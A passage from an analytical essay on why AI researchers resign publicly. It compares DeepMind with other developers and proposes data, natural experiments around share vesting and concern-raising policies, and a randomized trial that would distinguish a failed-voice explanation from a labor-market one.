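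DeepMind may be the more useful comparison. Its researchers have been leaving faster relative to hiring, mostly for other jobs, yet none of the well-known public resignations came from its British headquarters. This suggests that easy movement between companies is not enough to produce public protest. Britain's non-compete clauses may explain the lack of public resignations, but DeepMind's staff may also have fewer objections or better ways to raise them.

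### Data that would separate the explanations

AI developers already hold much of the information that outsiders lack. The most useful records would be:

- a complete list of departures, with each person's team, length of service and next job, so that quiet exits count as well as public ones;
- every serious safety objection, what managers did about it, and whether the person who raised it was still there a year later;
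- the dates on which each person's shares vested and could first be sold;
- the results of repeated anonymous staff surveys, which would include people who stay.

Companies could give these records to an independent researcher under a confidentiality agreement, since publishing them in full would identify people. The researcher could then compare employees who had similar shares and job prospects but got different responses to their objections. If those whose objections failed were much more likely to resign publicly, that would support the failed-voice explanation. Comparing employees who got the same response but stood to lose different amounts by leaving would test the labor-market explanation.

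Some events, such as Anthropic's public offering, change the cost of leaving without changing how managers treat objections. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated October 26, and 凤凰网 reported that the company had completed the offering by late November. If several employees resign and criticize the company soon after the usual waiting period for selling shares ends, without a new dispute, the cost of leaving had probably been holding them back. Other events change how a company handles objections while pay and contracts stay the same, such as OpenAI's new policy on raising concerns in January 2026. If public resignations then fell at OpenAI compared with its rivals, that would be good evidence for the failed-voice explanation, although the security incidents that summer make this comparison unreliable.

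A developer could also run its own version of the Indian trials by giving a randomly chosen half of its research teams direct access to someone with the authority to delay a launch. Public resignations are too rare to compare over a year or two, but the company could compare how many people objected, how often an objection changed a decision, and how many people quit. Suppose it had 2,000 researchers, 15 percent of whom normally quit each year, and the new channel reduced quitting by 20 percent, as the survey did in the clothing factories. About 150 people would quit from the teams without the channel and 120 from the teams with it, a difference barely large enough to distinguish from chance. Changes in launch decisions would be easier to interpret, and they matter more to people outside the company.
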